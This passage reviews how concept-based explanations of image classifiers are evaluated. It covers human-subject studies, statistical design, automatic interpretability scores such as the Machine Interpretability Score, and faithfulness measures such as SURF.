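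The size of a change doesn't show an attribute's importance either. Shape changed more than colour in the images, although the classifier relied more on colour. A participant who ranked the attributes by how much they changed would have put these two in the wrong order. The study's questions were only about relevance, so this mistake could not affect anyone's score.

Counterfactuals also require either an invertible network, which can run backwards, or a separate image generator, as in StylEx. The invertible network produced convincing images of the abstract animals, but the result gives little indication of how well people would do with less convincing counterfactuals of real scenes.

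### Biases that participants already suspect

Discovered concepts did much better in a study with an easier bias. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) trained one classifier to rely on a thick black border around photographs and another to ignore it. They told participants about the border and asked them to judge from an explanation whether it had influenced a prediction. Each group of 25 people saw explanations from one of five methods.

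Their own method, CRP, treats each channel of a network as a concept. It divides the class score backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each activation contributed. If one activation supplied three of the four units of input to another, it receives three quarters of the other's share. To make a heatmap for a channel, CRP keeps only the part of the score that passes through that channel. Its example pictures are the ones in which the channel contributed most to a prediction, which are not always the ones that activate it most.

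People who saw CRP's explanations recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of cases and correctly ruled it out in 72.6%. The next best method, Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps, had rates of 74.9% and 52.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The results are encouraging, but a border occupies a separate area at the edge of the picture. Achtibat and colleagues also acknowledge that participants knew exactly what to look for. No group saw only the pictures and outputs, so the study shows an advantage over heatmaps but does not test whether CRP is better than no explanation.

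Their paper also describes a channel in a standard ImageNet classifier that responded to thin white lettering. The classifier used it to recognise "safe", "whistle" and "mop", because many pictures in those classes carry a watermark. The same channel helped to detect a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs. Whether reliance on a concept is a bias can therefore depend on the class, so an answer key may have no single right answer to a question about the system as a whole.

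A study of labelled concepts shows most clearly why it matters to know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some classifiers relied on a planted signal, such as a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The researchers counted a classifier as relying on a signal if adding it switched the prediction to the associated class in more than 85% of pictures.

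In half of the conditions, participants were told that signals might have been planted. Among participants who saw TCAV scores, the informed ones gave the biased classifiers a median rating of 2, and the uninformed ones gave them 3, the middle of the scale. Participants who saw no explanation of the classifier gave a median rating of 4, whether or not they were informed. TCAV was the only method that led informed participants to clearly reject a biased classifier, and no method led uninformed participants to do so.

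Discovered concepts are meant to fill this gap, but Adebayo and colleagues didn't test them. Ratings in their study also depend on more than whether people found the bias. In pilot studies for Two4Two, Sixt and colleagues found that people would approve a classifier even when they knew it was biased. Asking people whether the model relies on each attribute avoids this problem.

### Later tests with discovered concepts

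Most later work has either asked people to correct a model's concepts or had no human participants. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) had six people inspect concepts discovered by the classifier PIP-Net and mark the ones that seemed spurious. For each concept, participants saw the ten image patches that activated it most strongly. PIP-Net makes its decisions directly from its concepts, so the researchers could delete the ones people marked. One task used Waterbirds, an image dataset in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land.

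The researchers scored the classifier on the group of pictures it handled worst, such as water birds on land. Removing the marked concepts raised accuracy on that group from 71.9% to 74.4% on Waterbirds and from 52.4% to 55.0% on another dataset, MetaShift. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs.

Gains can be this small even when people mark the right concepts because, as Enouen and Galhotra point out, the remaining concepts can still carry information from the ones people removed. When they also reweighted and altered the training pictures to break the connection between the marked concepts and the labels, accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds rose to 79.4%. Accuracy therefore depends on the repair method as well as on which concepts people mark. The study doesn't report how many spurious concepts participants found, and it had no group that looked only at pictures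 and outputs.

The task is also easier than the one with Peeky and Stretchy. A person can mark a patch of bamboo as spurious just by knowing that bamboo isn't part of a bird, without working out whether the classifier relies on it.

As part of a study in *DEXTER* (2025) with 100 crowd workers, participants read reports about classifiers trained with and without a gender bias. They rated how well each report reflected the presence or absence of the bias. This tests whether a written explanation conveys a bias clearly, but the participants didn't have to discover anything from visual concepts.

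Other recent methods search for biased concepts automatically:

- *ConceptScope* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find attributes that are unusually common in one class of a dataset. On three collections with known biases, including Waterbirds, it identified the planted attributes better than three earlier methods.
- *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) ranks concepts by how they would have to change to correct the classifier's mistakes. The ranking recovered the known bias in Waterbirds, but for photographs of celebrities the top concepts only partly matched the labelled attribute, gender.
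- *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for concepts that strongly influence a class but rarely occur with it. Its examples include "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds.

These methods could help with the weakest point of the Two4Two study, which is how it chose the concepts to show. Instead of the five concepts with the highest correlation, participants could see the ones an automatic search flagged as likely biases. They would still have to work out what each concept meant. The concept that partly matched gender would be a good one to test, because people might read it as "gender" when the classifier relies on something related, such as hair or make-up.

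No published study appears to have repeated the Two4Two test with CRAFT or a sparse autoencoder, although the generator, classifier and questionnaire are public. A repeat could use an ordinary classifier with non-negative activations and compare the sorted pictures with and without concepts. It could include two biases, one that overlaps with other attributes, such as the animal's colour, and one that has its own place in the picture, such as the background.

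## Choosing the comparison group, the participants and the number of concepts

Before recruiting participants, anyone repeating the Two4Two test or running a new study of discovered concepts has to decide what to compare the concepts with, how many concepts to show, who should take part, and how to divide the budget between people and concepts. A poor choice on any of these can spoil a study even if the task is sound.

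### The comparison group

The most important comparison is with the baseline group, which should see as many pictures as the other groups. Sixt and colleagues chose 50 pictures for every condition after pilot studies showed that participants' attention was limited. They tried several baseline designs before settling on a grid sorted by the model's output. Showing the same pictures in random order would have been a weaker baseline, making almost any method look better by comparison.

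Where possible, another group should see labelled concepts. If people learn nothing from discovered concepts, they may not have worked out what the concepts were, or they may have known but been unable to use them. Suppose the baseline group correctly predicts 70% of a police-van classifier's labels and the group with discovered concepts predicts 71%. If a group that sees the words "tyre", "badge" and "road" predicts 85%, people can evidently use concepts once they have names for them. If that group also predicts 71%, better names probably won't help. The comparison is only fair if the classifier relies on the labelled concepts, which researchers have to check separately.

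A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem because its designers train it to predict labelled concepts first and then compute its answer from those predictions. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested such models with 104 laypeople who played blackjack. In 14 of each person's 15 games, a model suggested a move based on a picture of the cards. Its concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. The participants were divided into eight groups of 13, four with an accurate model and four with a less accurate one. For each model, one group saw only the suggested move, one also saw the concepts, and two could also change the concepts' values and watch the suggestion change.

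| | Moves that agreed with the model | Correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, no concepts | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| Accurate model, concepts | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate model, no concepts | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Less accurate model, concepts | 73.9% | 81.4% |

Furby and colleagues conclude in their abstract that people agreed more with the model but did not become significantly more accurate. People who changed concept values were indeed not significantly more accurate than the others (*p* = 0.27 and 0.195 in two comparisons). But the paper reports significant gains in both agreement (*p* = 0.036) and accuracy (*p* = 0.042) from seeing the concepts.

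Both gains are uncertain. The accuracy test was one-sided, counting only differences in the expected direction, and the agreement test appears to have been one-sided too. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.08 and 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The margins of error for agreement also seem to have been calculated as if each group's 330 or so moves were independent, although only 13 people made them.

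The results for changing concept values have another weakness. Only 23 of the 52 people who could change values did so, and they may have differed from the rest in skill or curiosity. Random assignment can't make these two groups comparable, because participants decided for themselves whether to change values.

Even with names supplied, concepts improved accuracy by only about five points. This result may understate the benefit, since anyone can add up blackjack cards without help. Agreement with the model is also a poor measure of understanding here, because participants could see its suggestion and just follow it.

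### The number of concepts

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied how many labelled concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each person ten pictures that a model had classified by scene, such as bedroom. Three groups marked each of 8, 16 or 32 concepts as present or absent. The interface used these answers to compute a score for each of four classes, and participants then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

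| | Concepts present that people recognised | Median time per picture | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | not tested | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer overall and missed more of them. But they spent less time on each one, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 with 32, so some of the extra mistakes may be due to rushing.

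For the concept groups, the last column measures how well people recognised concepts, not what they understood about the model, because Ramaswamy and colleagues took the class with the highest score as the prediction. They had also selected pictures for which correct answers would always lead to the model's class, so every wrong prediction in these groups came from mistakes in recognising concepts.

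Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 32 concepts, but no participant did the task with more than 32. They base this limit mainly on a later question, in which participants saw how many of the model's predictions could be explained with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts and chose the version they preferred. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. This is useful evidence of how many concepts people will tolerate, but it doesn't show that understanding breaks down at 32. Recognition had already dropped by about 11 points between 8 and 16 concepts.

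The limit is probably lower for discovered concepts than for labelled ones, because participants must interpret a row of pictures for each concept instead of reading one word. At ten pictures each, 32 concepts would need 320 pictures, more than six times as many as Sixt and colleagues thought people could attend to. Researchers could measure the limit by giving different groups 5, 10 and 20 concepts from the same model. They should also report how well each set reproduces the model's outputs.

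### Experts and laypeople

An "expert" can be someone who knows about machine learning or about the subject of the pictures. Knowing about neural networks is unlikely to help anyone recognise a tyre. Ramaswamy and colleagues make a similar point about their recognition task, though they expect developers might accept more complicated explanations than laypeople.

Participants' knowledge of the subject matters more. A dermatologist may immediately name a pattern in photographs of skin that a layperson can only call "rough". If a method is meant for dermatologists, testing it with laypeople could make its concepts look less clear than dermatologists would find them.

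Finding enough specialists is difficult. Furby and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 doctors and trainees each diagnosed skin conditions from ten photographs with the help of a concept bottleneck model. The six who also had heatmaps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the other six, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.09). With six people in a group, one unusually good diagnostician can shift the average by several points. All 12 saw the concepts, so the study can't show whether the concepts helped.

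Two4Two avoids the shortage by using invented animals, because laypeople can learn all they need to know about them in a few minutes. This works well for comparing explanation methods, but it can't show how a dermatologist would use such a method.

### Comprehension checks and exclusions

Paid online participants sometimes rush or misunderstand the task, which can hide a real effect. Sixt and colleagues therefore replaced anyone who skipped a tutorial video, failed a comprehension test twice, ran out of time or withdrew consent. In the main study, they replaced 145 people to get 240 completed responses. Two annotators then read the written answers, and the researchers excluded another 48 people for copied text or serious misunderstandings. This left 192 of the at least 385 people who started, or about half, for the analysis.

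Exclusions can bias a result if they affect the groups differently. The 48 people excluded were 9 from the baseline group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group, out of 80 in each. If people in every group had been equally likely to be excluded, an imbalance this large would occur only about one time in twenty. Confusing concepts may have led some participants to write confused answers, which the annotators took as a sign that they had misunderstood the task. Excluding those people would make the concepts look better than they were.

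Even if all 21 people dropped from the concept group had scored 100% and all nine dropped from the baseline group had scored zero, the concept group would still have been more than 20 points behind. Its average would have risen from 32.2% to 50.0%, and the baseline group's would have fallen from 80.8% to 71.7%. The counterfactual group's small lead over the baseline group is much easier to reverse. If everyone dropped from those two groups had scored 50%, the baseline group would have been slightly ahead.

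The 145 replacements could also have introduced bias, because one of the comprehension tests covered the participant's own type of explanation. If the test on concepts was harder, the concept group would have lost more of its weaker participants. The paper doesn't report how many replacements were made in each group.

Researchers can avoid most of this by checking attention and general comprehension before they assign people to groups. If they have to exclude people later, they should report how many they excluded from each group and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

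### Preregistration and independent repeats

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan sets out the predictions, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people and the statistical tests. Without it, researchers can try several analyses and report the one that worked, perhaps without realising it. If a method has no effect and researchers make five independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

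The plan by Sixt and colleagues specified 80 people per group, the score they would use and exact cut-offs, such as a minimum of 30 seconds for the answers. It was vaguer about completed responses, which they would exclude only if the written answers revealed "a serious misunderstanding". They dropped a fifth of the responses under this rule. The two annotators agreed only moderately well, with a kappa of 0.643, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Readers can see how much depended on judgment because the plan is public.

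Preregistration can't prevent researchers from designing a study that suits their own method, so an independent team needs to repeat the studies that gave conflicting results for CRAFT. Such a team would have less reason to favour any method, but it might set one up badly. It could reduce this risk by asking each method's inventors to approve the settings before it collects data.

### Many concepts or many answers per concept

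A study with a budget of 600 answers could test 20 concepts with 30 answers each, or 300 concepts with two answers each. For an average over all of a model's concepts, testing more concepts is better. If *k* is the number of concepts and *N* the total number of answers, the variance of the average is roughly

*B*²/*k* + *W*²/*N*,

where *B* is the standard deviation of the concepts' true scores and *W* is the standard deviation of single answers about one concept. Extra answers on the same concepts reduce only the second term. If *B* is 15 percentage points and *W* is 45, the average has a standard error of 3.8 points with 20 concepts and 2.0 points with 300.

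Colin and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a pilot before comparing six vision models. They collected answers about 80 neurons in DINOv2, then repeatedly computed the model's score from part of the data. The standard deviation of the score was 0.014 when they used 30 neurons with all their answers, and 0.028 when they cut the data to one image and three trials per neuron.

The pilot is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because it didn't hold the total number of answers constant. It also compared each smaller sample's score with the score for the 80 neurons the sample was drawn from. The standard deviation was only 0.006 for samples of 60, but each of those samples contained three quarters of the 80 neurons. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.013 for 60 neurons drawn from a much larger set. The case for testing more concepts still holds, because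 researchers can't learn what untested concepts are like by collecting more answers about the tested ones.

To support a claim about a particular concept, researchers need many people to judge that concept. For example, if about 70% of people recognise the tyre concept, researchers need about 80 participants to estimate that share to within ten percentage points. Naming tests need at least two descriptions of each concept to measure agreement.

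### The number of people and the cost

Testing more concepts doesn't remove the need for enough people, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. The number required depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between a concept group and a baseline group, and they expect individual scores to have a standard deviation of 20 points. They choose a two-sided test at the 5% level and a power of 80%, meaning that the study would detect a true difference of this size four times out of five. The number of people per group is

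*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 10² ≈ 63.

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. If a fifth of the responses are unusable, the researchers need to collect about 79 per group.

The number of people needed depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported values between 22 and 30 points for predicting the model's output, and at 30 points each group would need about 142 people. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number needed. With a standard deviation of 20 and 30 people per group, as in some of the prediction tests, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. A non-significant result from a study of that size is weak evidence about whether concepts give a smaller benefit.

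Most research groups can afford studies of this size. Sixt and colleagues spent about £5,000 in all, including preliminary studies and software licences. They estimate that repeating both studies would cost about £2,500 without the licences, and that comparing one new method with the baseline would cost about £1,400. Ramaswamy and colleagues spent about $800 on their 125 participants.

### A checklist for reading a study

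- Did a baseline group see the same number of pictures, with the model's outputs, and did the concept group beat it? A win over another explanation method is not enough.
- How did the researchers choose the concepts they showed, and how many did they leave out?
- Did participants have the knowledge that the method's intended users would have?
- How many people started in each group, and how many did the researchers analyse?
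- Did the researchers register the main comparison in advance?
- How many concepts and how many people does each average cover? With fewer than about 60 people per group, a study can easily miss a ten-point difference.
- Did the method's inventors run the study, and has anyone else repeated it?

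## What automatic scores can replace

The forced-choice comparison of nine vision models cost at least $12,000 and covered only 767 neurons, whereas a single sparse autoencoder can return ten times as many concepts. Researchers therefore often report automatic scores. Some use a language model in place of participants and others measure how similar a concept's pictures are, but both estimate whether people would find the concept clear. Faithfulness scores measure how well the concepts account for the model's outputs, which participants cannot see.

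### Language models as participants

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the autointerpretability score, which other researchers had developed for language models, to vision. It works much like the describability test, except that a program both writes the description and uses it. The score takes five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the patch activations of a vision model.
2. Divide each picture into a 4 by 4 grid and have a captioning program, LLaVA 1.5, describe the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
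3. Find the ten pictures that activate a unit most. Give a language model the captions for five of them, with the unit's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask for the common concept in one sentence.
4. Give a language model that sentence and the captions for ten new pictures (the other five strong ones and five random ones), and ask it to predict the activation in all 160 squares.
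5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a useless description scores about 0.

The researchers used Gemma, a family of language models, for steps 3 and 4. Gemma described one unit in an autoencoder trained on bird photographs as green vegetation, and the score was 0.76. But one caption in step 3 described blue sky with clouds, where the activation was 6, the same as for a leaf and higher than for a patch of grass. Patches of feathers had an activation of 3. "Background" might therefore be a better description than "vegetation".

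A doubtful description can score this well partly because half of the new pictures are random, which makes the test as lenient as one with intruders from another class. Replacing the random pictures with ones that activate the unit moderately would make the test stricter.

The score also depends on the programs used. The same autoencoder averaged 0.20 with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.35 with a twelve-billion-parameter one. Shuffling the captions reduced the larger model's average to −0.01, so the captions do contain relevant information. But Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that captions lose visual detail, and that a low score may come from the captioning program or the language model rather than the unit.

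### The check against 16 people

To compare the score with human judgment, Chiaburu and colleagues recruited 21 people and excluded five whose descriptions of both units were missing or very vague, leaving 16. They tested two units, one responding to branches and the other to water. Participants studied five pictures with the activations printed on the squares, described the concept, and then marked each square of ten new pictures as low, medium or high.

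For each new picture, the researchers scored the answers by how well they correlated with the actual activations. They left out six of the 20 pictures because the unit was inactive everywhere in them. Across the other 14, Gemma's scores correlated at 0.62 with the participants' scores (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

This is modest evidence that pictures that are easy for Gemma are also easy for people. The interval includes both a very weak relationship and a strong one. A more basic problem is that the check compares pictures, whereas researchers use the score to compare units and autoencoders. Gemma scored 0.66 on the branches unit and 0.88 on the water unit, and people scored 0.51 and 0.63. Both did better on water, but with only two units they would agree on the order half the time by chance. If the water pictures were easier, that could also explain much of the correlation across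 the 14 pictures.

Most participants recognised both concepts, so the check doesn't show whether people fail to understand units with low scores. A better check would include perhaps 50 units with a wide range of scores.

Gemma also did better than the participants on both units, which Chiaburu and colleagues count in the method's favour. But this is a drawback if a language model is meant to stand in for people, because a unit could get a high score and still puzzle people. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that its computed measures of clarity often outperformed participants, and suggests that such measures can be more reliable than humans. That may be true when a task has a known right answer, but it makes little sense when the aim is to measure what people understand.

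Newer language models can take images as input, so they don't need captions. In a pilot study for *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two such models rated synthetic images of 100 autoencoder units without knowing which method had produced them. All six rated the same method highest, but agreeing on the best of three methods is fairly easy. For text models, *ConSim* (2025) replaced the participants in a prediction test with language models.

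### Standard autoencoder scores

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared the autointerpretability score with six standard measures on 27 autoencoders that covered three designs, three vision models and three sets of pictures. These measures included how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations, how few units are active, and how much the concept vectors overlap. Of the 21 pairs of measures, three had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and only one of those was in the expected direction. The autointerpretability score did not correlate strongly with any of the other measures.

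The comparison is a good reason not to treat sparsity or accurate reconstruction as evidence that people will understand an autoencoder's concepts. But two of the three designs had unusually many active units. About half of the units were active at a time in one and 20% in the other, compared with at most 0.5% in the larger autoencoders that Colin and colleagues tested with people. The third design, with 0.8% of its units active, was sparse in the usual sense and had the highest average autointerpretability score, 0.35, compared with 0.26 and 0.08 for the others. The measures might agree more or less closely among autoencoders that researchers would actually use.

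### The Monosemanticity Score

If a unit has one clear meaning, the pictures that activate it should look alike. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, turned this idea into the Monosemanticity Score. A second vision model, usually DINOv2, converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the cosine for two pictures' lists gives their similarity *s*. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different pictures, weighted by how strongly both activate the unit:

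MS = Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ*s*ₙₘ / Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ,

where *a*ₙ is the unit's activation for picture *n*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. Suppose a unit is fully active on ten nearly identical pictures out of 1,000 and inactive on the rest. Dividing by the total weight gives a score of about 1, while dividing by the number of pairs gives 90/999,000, or about 0.0001. Pach and colleagues report scores of up to 1.00 for sparse units, so they must have divided by the total weight.

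Chiaburu and colleagues give the formula as printed, and their averages are tiny, from 0.0004 to 0.106. If they used that formula, their version of the score mainly reflects how often a unit is active. Their published averages give a correlation of about −0.33 between this version and the autointerpretability score. That correlation provides little evidence about the score that Pach and colleagues tested.

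In that test, 71 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared 1,000 pairs of units. They saw the 16 pictures that activated each unit most strongly and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice matched the score for 79.0% of pairs, where chance is 50%.

Agreement rose steadily with the difference between two units' scores, from 56% for differences below 0.1 to 93.5% (in the text) or 100% (in an appendix table) for differences above 0.8. The score is therefore useful for separating very coherent units from very mixed ones, but hardly useful for choosing between two units with similar scores.

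The participants judged nearly the same thing that the score measures, so the study doesn't show that people could name the concept or find it in a new picture. Comparing whole pictures also misses some clear concepts. For example, a unit that detects dark curves might be active on tyres, archways and cups. It would score low because the photographs are so different, even if heatmaps made the curve obvious.

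### The Machine Interpretability Score

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated the forced-choice test. Their program uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity tuned to human judgments, to compare each of the two new images with the strongly and weakly activating reference images.

Suppose the image that activates the unit strongly has an average similarity of 0.60 with the strong references and 0.30 with the weak ones, while the other image has similarities of 0.35 and 0.50. The program calculates

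*d* = (0.60 − 0.30) − (0.35 − 0.50) = 0.45

and converts *d* into a probability of choosing correctly, 1/(1 + e^(−*d*/0.16)) ≈ 0.94. The average over 20 such trials is the Machine Interpretability Score. (The paper multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing, but its scores of up to 0.99 would then be impossible.)

This score has the best human validation of any described here. The researchers compared it with existing human scores for 767 neurons and similar units, each based on about 30 people's answers. The correlation was 0.80 across units and 0.98 across models. Because the human scores contain some random error, the researchers estimate that even a perfect automatic score would reach only about 0.82 across units.

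The score also predicted how well people would do on units that nobody had tested. 236 new participants took the forced-choice test on the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from each of two models. They did best on high-scoring units and worst on low-scoring ones, with a correlation of 0.85 between score and performance. Choosing extreme units makes a high correlation easier to get, but the predictions were still correct.

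A score can correlate highly with human results across models and still predict them poorly for individual units. With LPIPS, an older measure of image similarity, the correlation across models was also 0.98, but across units it was only about 0.5. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) had already reported that an LPIPS-based program predicted people's choices fairly well for a network's early layers but less well for later ones. A score used to select concepts therefore needs to be validated across individual concepts.

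Simpler measures don't seem to predict how well people understand a unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* found no meaningful relationship between how easy a unit was to understand and either how rarely it was active or how concentrated its activation was in one spot. The later comparison of six models did find that compact activations went with better understanding, but it used averages for whole models.

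Like the forced-choice test, the Machine Interpretability Score rewards elimination. If the strong references in the example were equally similar to both new images, they would not help, but *d* would still be 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 and the probability 0.78. A program that imitates people well will also use this shortcut. Researchers could measure its effect by running the program with uninformative references, which would take almost no extra work.

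The score's great advantage is its low cost. Zimmermann and colleagues applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models, and they estimate that using human participants instead would have cost over a billion dollars. More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54. The comparison of six models was too small to settle whether accuracy and clarity conflict, but this result strengthens the suspicion that they do. However, both this result and the human validation concern neurons and similar units, not discovered concepts. When the researchers scored sparse autoencoders, they found little improvement over the original units in one layer (from 0.91 to at most 0.92) and more in another (from 0.85 to 0.92). They did not check these scores with people.

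A unit can also score high without being useful. When the researchers trained a network from scratch, its units' average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training pictures, then fell as the network became more accurate. They suspect the network first learned simple features, such as colours, and later replaced them with more complex ones.

Scores like these can replace people in a first screening, for example to pick 200 of an autoencoder's 7,680 units for a human study. The sample should include units with low scores, since otherwise researchers can't tell whether the program rejected concepts that people would have understood. The scores may also stop matching human judgment if researchers train models to score well. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that this could produce models that score very well but that people still don't understand.

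### Adding and removing concepts

Most tests of faithfulness add or remove concepts and measure how the output changes. Ghorbani and colleagues added ACE's concepts to a blank picture, starting with the most important, and found that the top five brought accuracy to within 80% of the original. They removed concepts by covering them in grey. Fel and colleagues removed CRAFT's concepts from the activations instead of the pixels, by setting the concepts' coefficients to zero.

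Kumar and Ahuja (2026) object in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that it is unclear how to remove a concept completely without affecting others. For example, a tyre covered in grey still has a round outline. They also point out that the altered input may be unlike anything the classifier has seen. If accuracy falls when a van has grey discs for wheels, it may be because the tyres mattered or because the picture is strange. CRAFT's version has the same problem, since the rebuilt activations may be ones that no real photograph would produce.

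ACE's result for adding concepts has another weakness, because its largest segments can contain most of an object. If one of the five concepts shows nearly the whole of a police van, we should expect the classifier to recognise the van.

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that tests based on removal are unreliable and avoid them altogether, which may go too far. If a test removes important and unimportant concepts of similar size in the same way, and the output changes much more for the important ones, the difference is less likely to come from strange inputs alone. The comparison still provides some evidence for a ranking of concepts, though not for how much each one contributes.

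### SURF

Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), leaves the picture alone and measures how well the concepts and their importances reproduce the model's outputs. For each class *i*, it calculates

*ŷ*ᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ*c*ᵢₖ,

where *c*ᵢₖ is how strongly the picture expresses concept *k* of that class and αᵢₖ is the concept's importance. If a picture has 2 units of "tyre" with an importance of 1.5 and 1 unit of "badge" with an importance of 3, the score for "police van" is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 3 = 6.

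SURF then compares these scores with the model's own scores for all classes. One error measure is the average absolute difference between the scores. The other converts the scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between those probabilities, which gives a number from 0 to 1. If the model gives "police van" 70%, "ambulance" 20% and "fire engine" 10%, and the concepts give 50%, 40% and 10%, the error is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.2.

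Kumar and Ahuja chose simple addition because it represents how a person would have to reason from the concepts to the output. The ICE paper's test, which runs the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network, ignores the concepts' importances. When Kumar and Ahuja replaced the importances in a perfect explanation with random numbers, the ICE test still gave a perfect result, while SURF's probability error rose from 0 to 0.862, compared with 0.883 when everything was random. This exposes a fault in the older ICE test, but it is weaker evidence for SURF, because the "perfect" explanation consisted of the last layer's own weights, which SURF's formula is bound to reproduce.

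They then tested seven extraction methods, with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of objects. The table shows five of the methods and the fully random explanation. The last column gives the correlation between the model's ranking of all classes and the ranking calculated from the concepts.

| | Probability error | Average error in class scores | Top class correct | Rank correlation |
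|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| Random explanation | 0.883 | 3.17 | 1.3% | 0.00 |

The other two methods, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO, had probability errors of 0.882 and 0.932. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful, including several that produce visually appealing concepts.

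CRAFT's probability error is almost the same as a random explanation's, yet its concepts identified the model's top class in nine out of ten pictures. Part of the error may come from scale. If the model's scores for two classes are 4 and 0, its probability for the first is 98%. Concepts that give scores of 0.4 and 0 pick the same class, but with a probability of only 60%. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which measure a share of variance and were not designed as weights that add up to a class score.

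Scale can't explain the low rank correlation, however. CRAFT's concepts usually indicate which class the model will choose, but show very little about how it ranks the others. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that this is because most of the methods extract concepts for each class only from that class's pictures, so the "ambulance" concepts may respond unpredictably to a police van. This may not matter to someone who wants to know why the model chose "police van", but it does matter to someone who wants to know why it didn't choose "ambulance". Participants needed that kind of comparison for the two species of fox, where concepts did not help them.

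Using more concepts made little difference for CRAFT and ICE. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved consistently before levelling off. SURF applies only to the last layer, because earlier layers don't affect the output by simple addition, so it can't evaluate how CRAFT splits concepts at earlier layers. SURF also doesn't measure whether people understand the concepts, and Kumar and Ahuja recommend reporting it alongside a test of interpretability.

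### Clear concepts and faithful concepts

A concept can be clear or unclear to people, and it can be faithful or unfaithful to the model. A person inspecting the police-van classifier could draw a different wrong conclusion in each case:

- Clear and faithful. The patches show tyres, and the classifier does rely on tyres. The user may conclude that it can't recognise a van without visible tyres, although the badge and the windows might be enough.
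- Clear but unfaithful. The patches show asphalt, and the classifier ignores it. The user trusts the patches and spends a week collecting photographs of vans on grass. Nothing in the display would warn her.
- Unclear but faithful. The classifier relies on something that has no name. The user dismisses the patches as noise and overlooks something that could make the classifier mistake an archway for a van.
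- Unclear and unfaithful. The patches have nothing obvious in common, and the classifier doesn't use what they share. The user concludes that the classifier works in a way nobody can understand, when a different extraction method might have returned clear concepts from the same activations.

Separate averages for clarity and faithfulness don't show how many concepts are both clear and faithful. If half of a method's concepts are clear and half are faithful, they could be the same half, or every clear concept could be unfaithful. SURF can't distinguish these cases because it rates a whole set of concepts at once. Researchers would need to measure the faithfulness of each concept they show to participants, for example by removing only that concept, and report how many of the clear ones the model uses.
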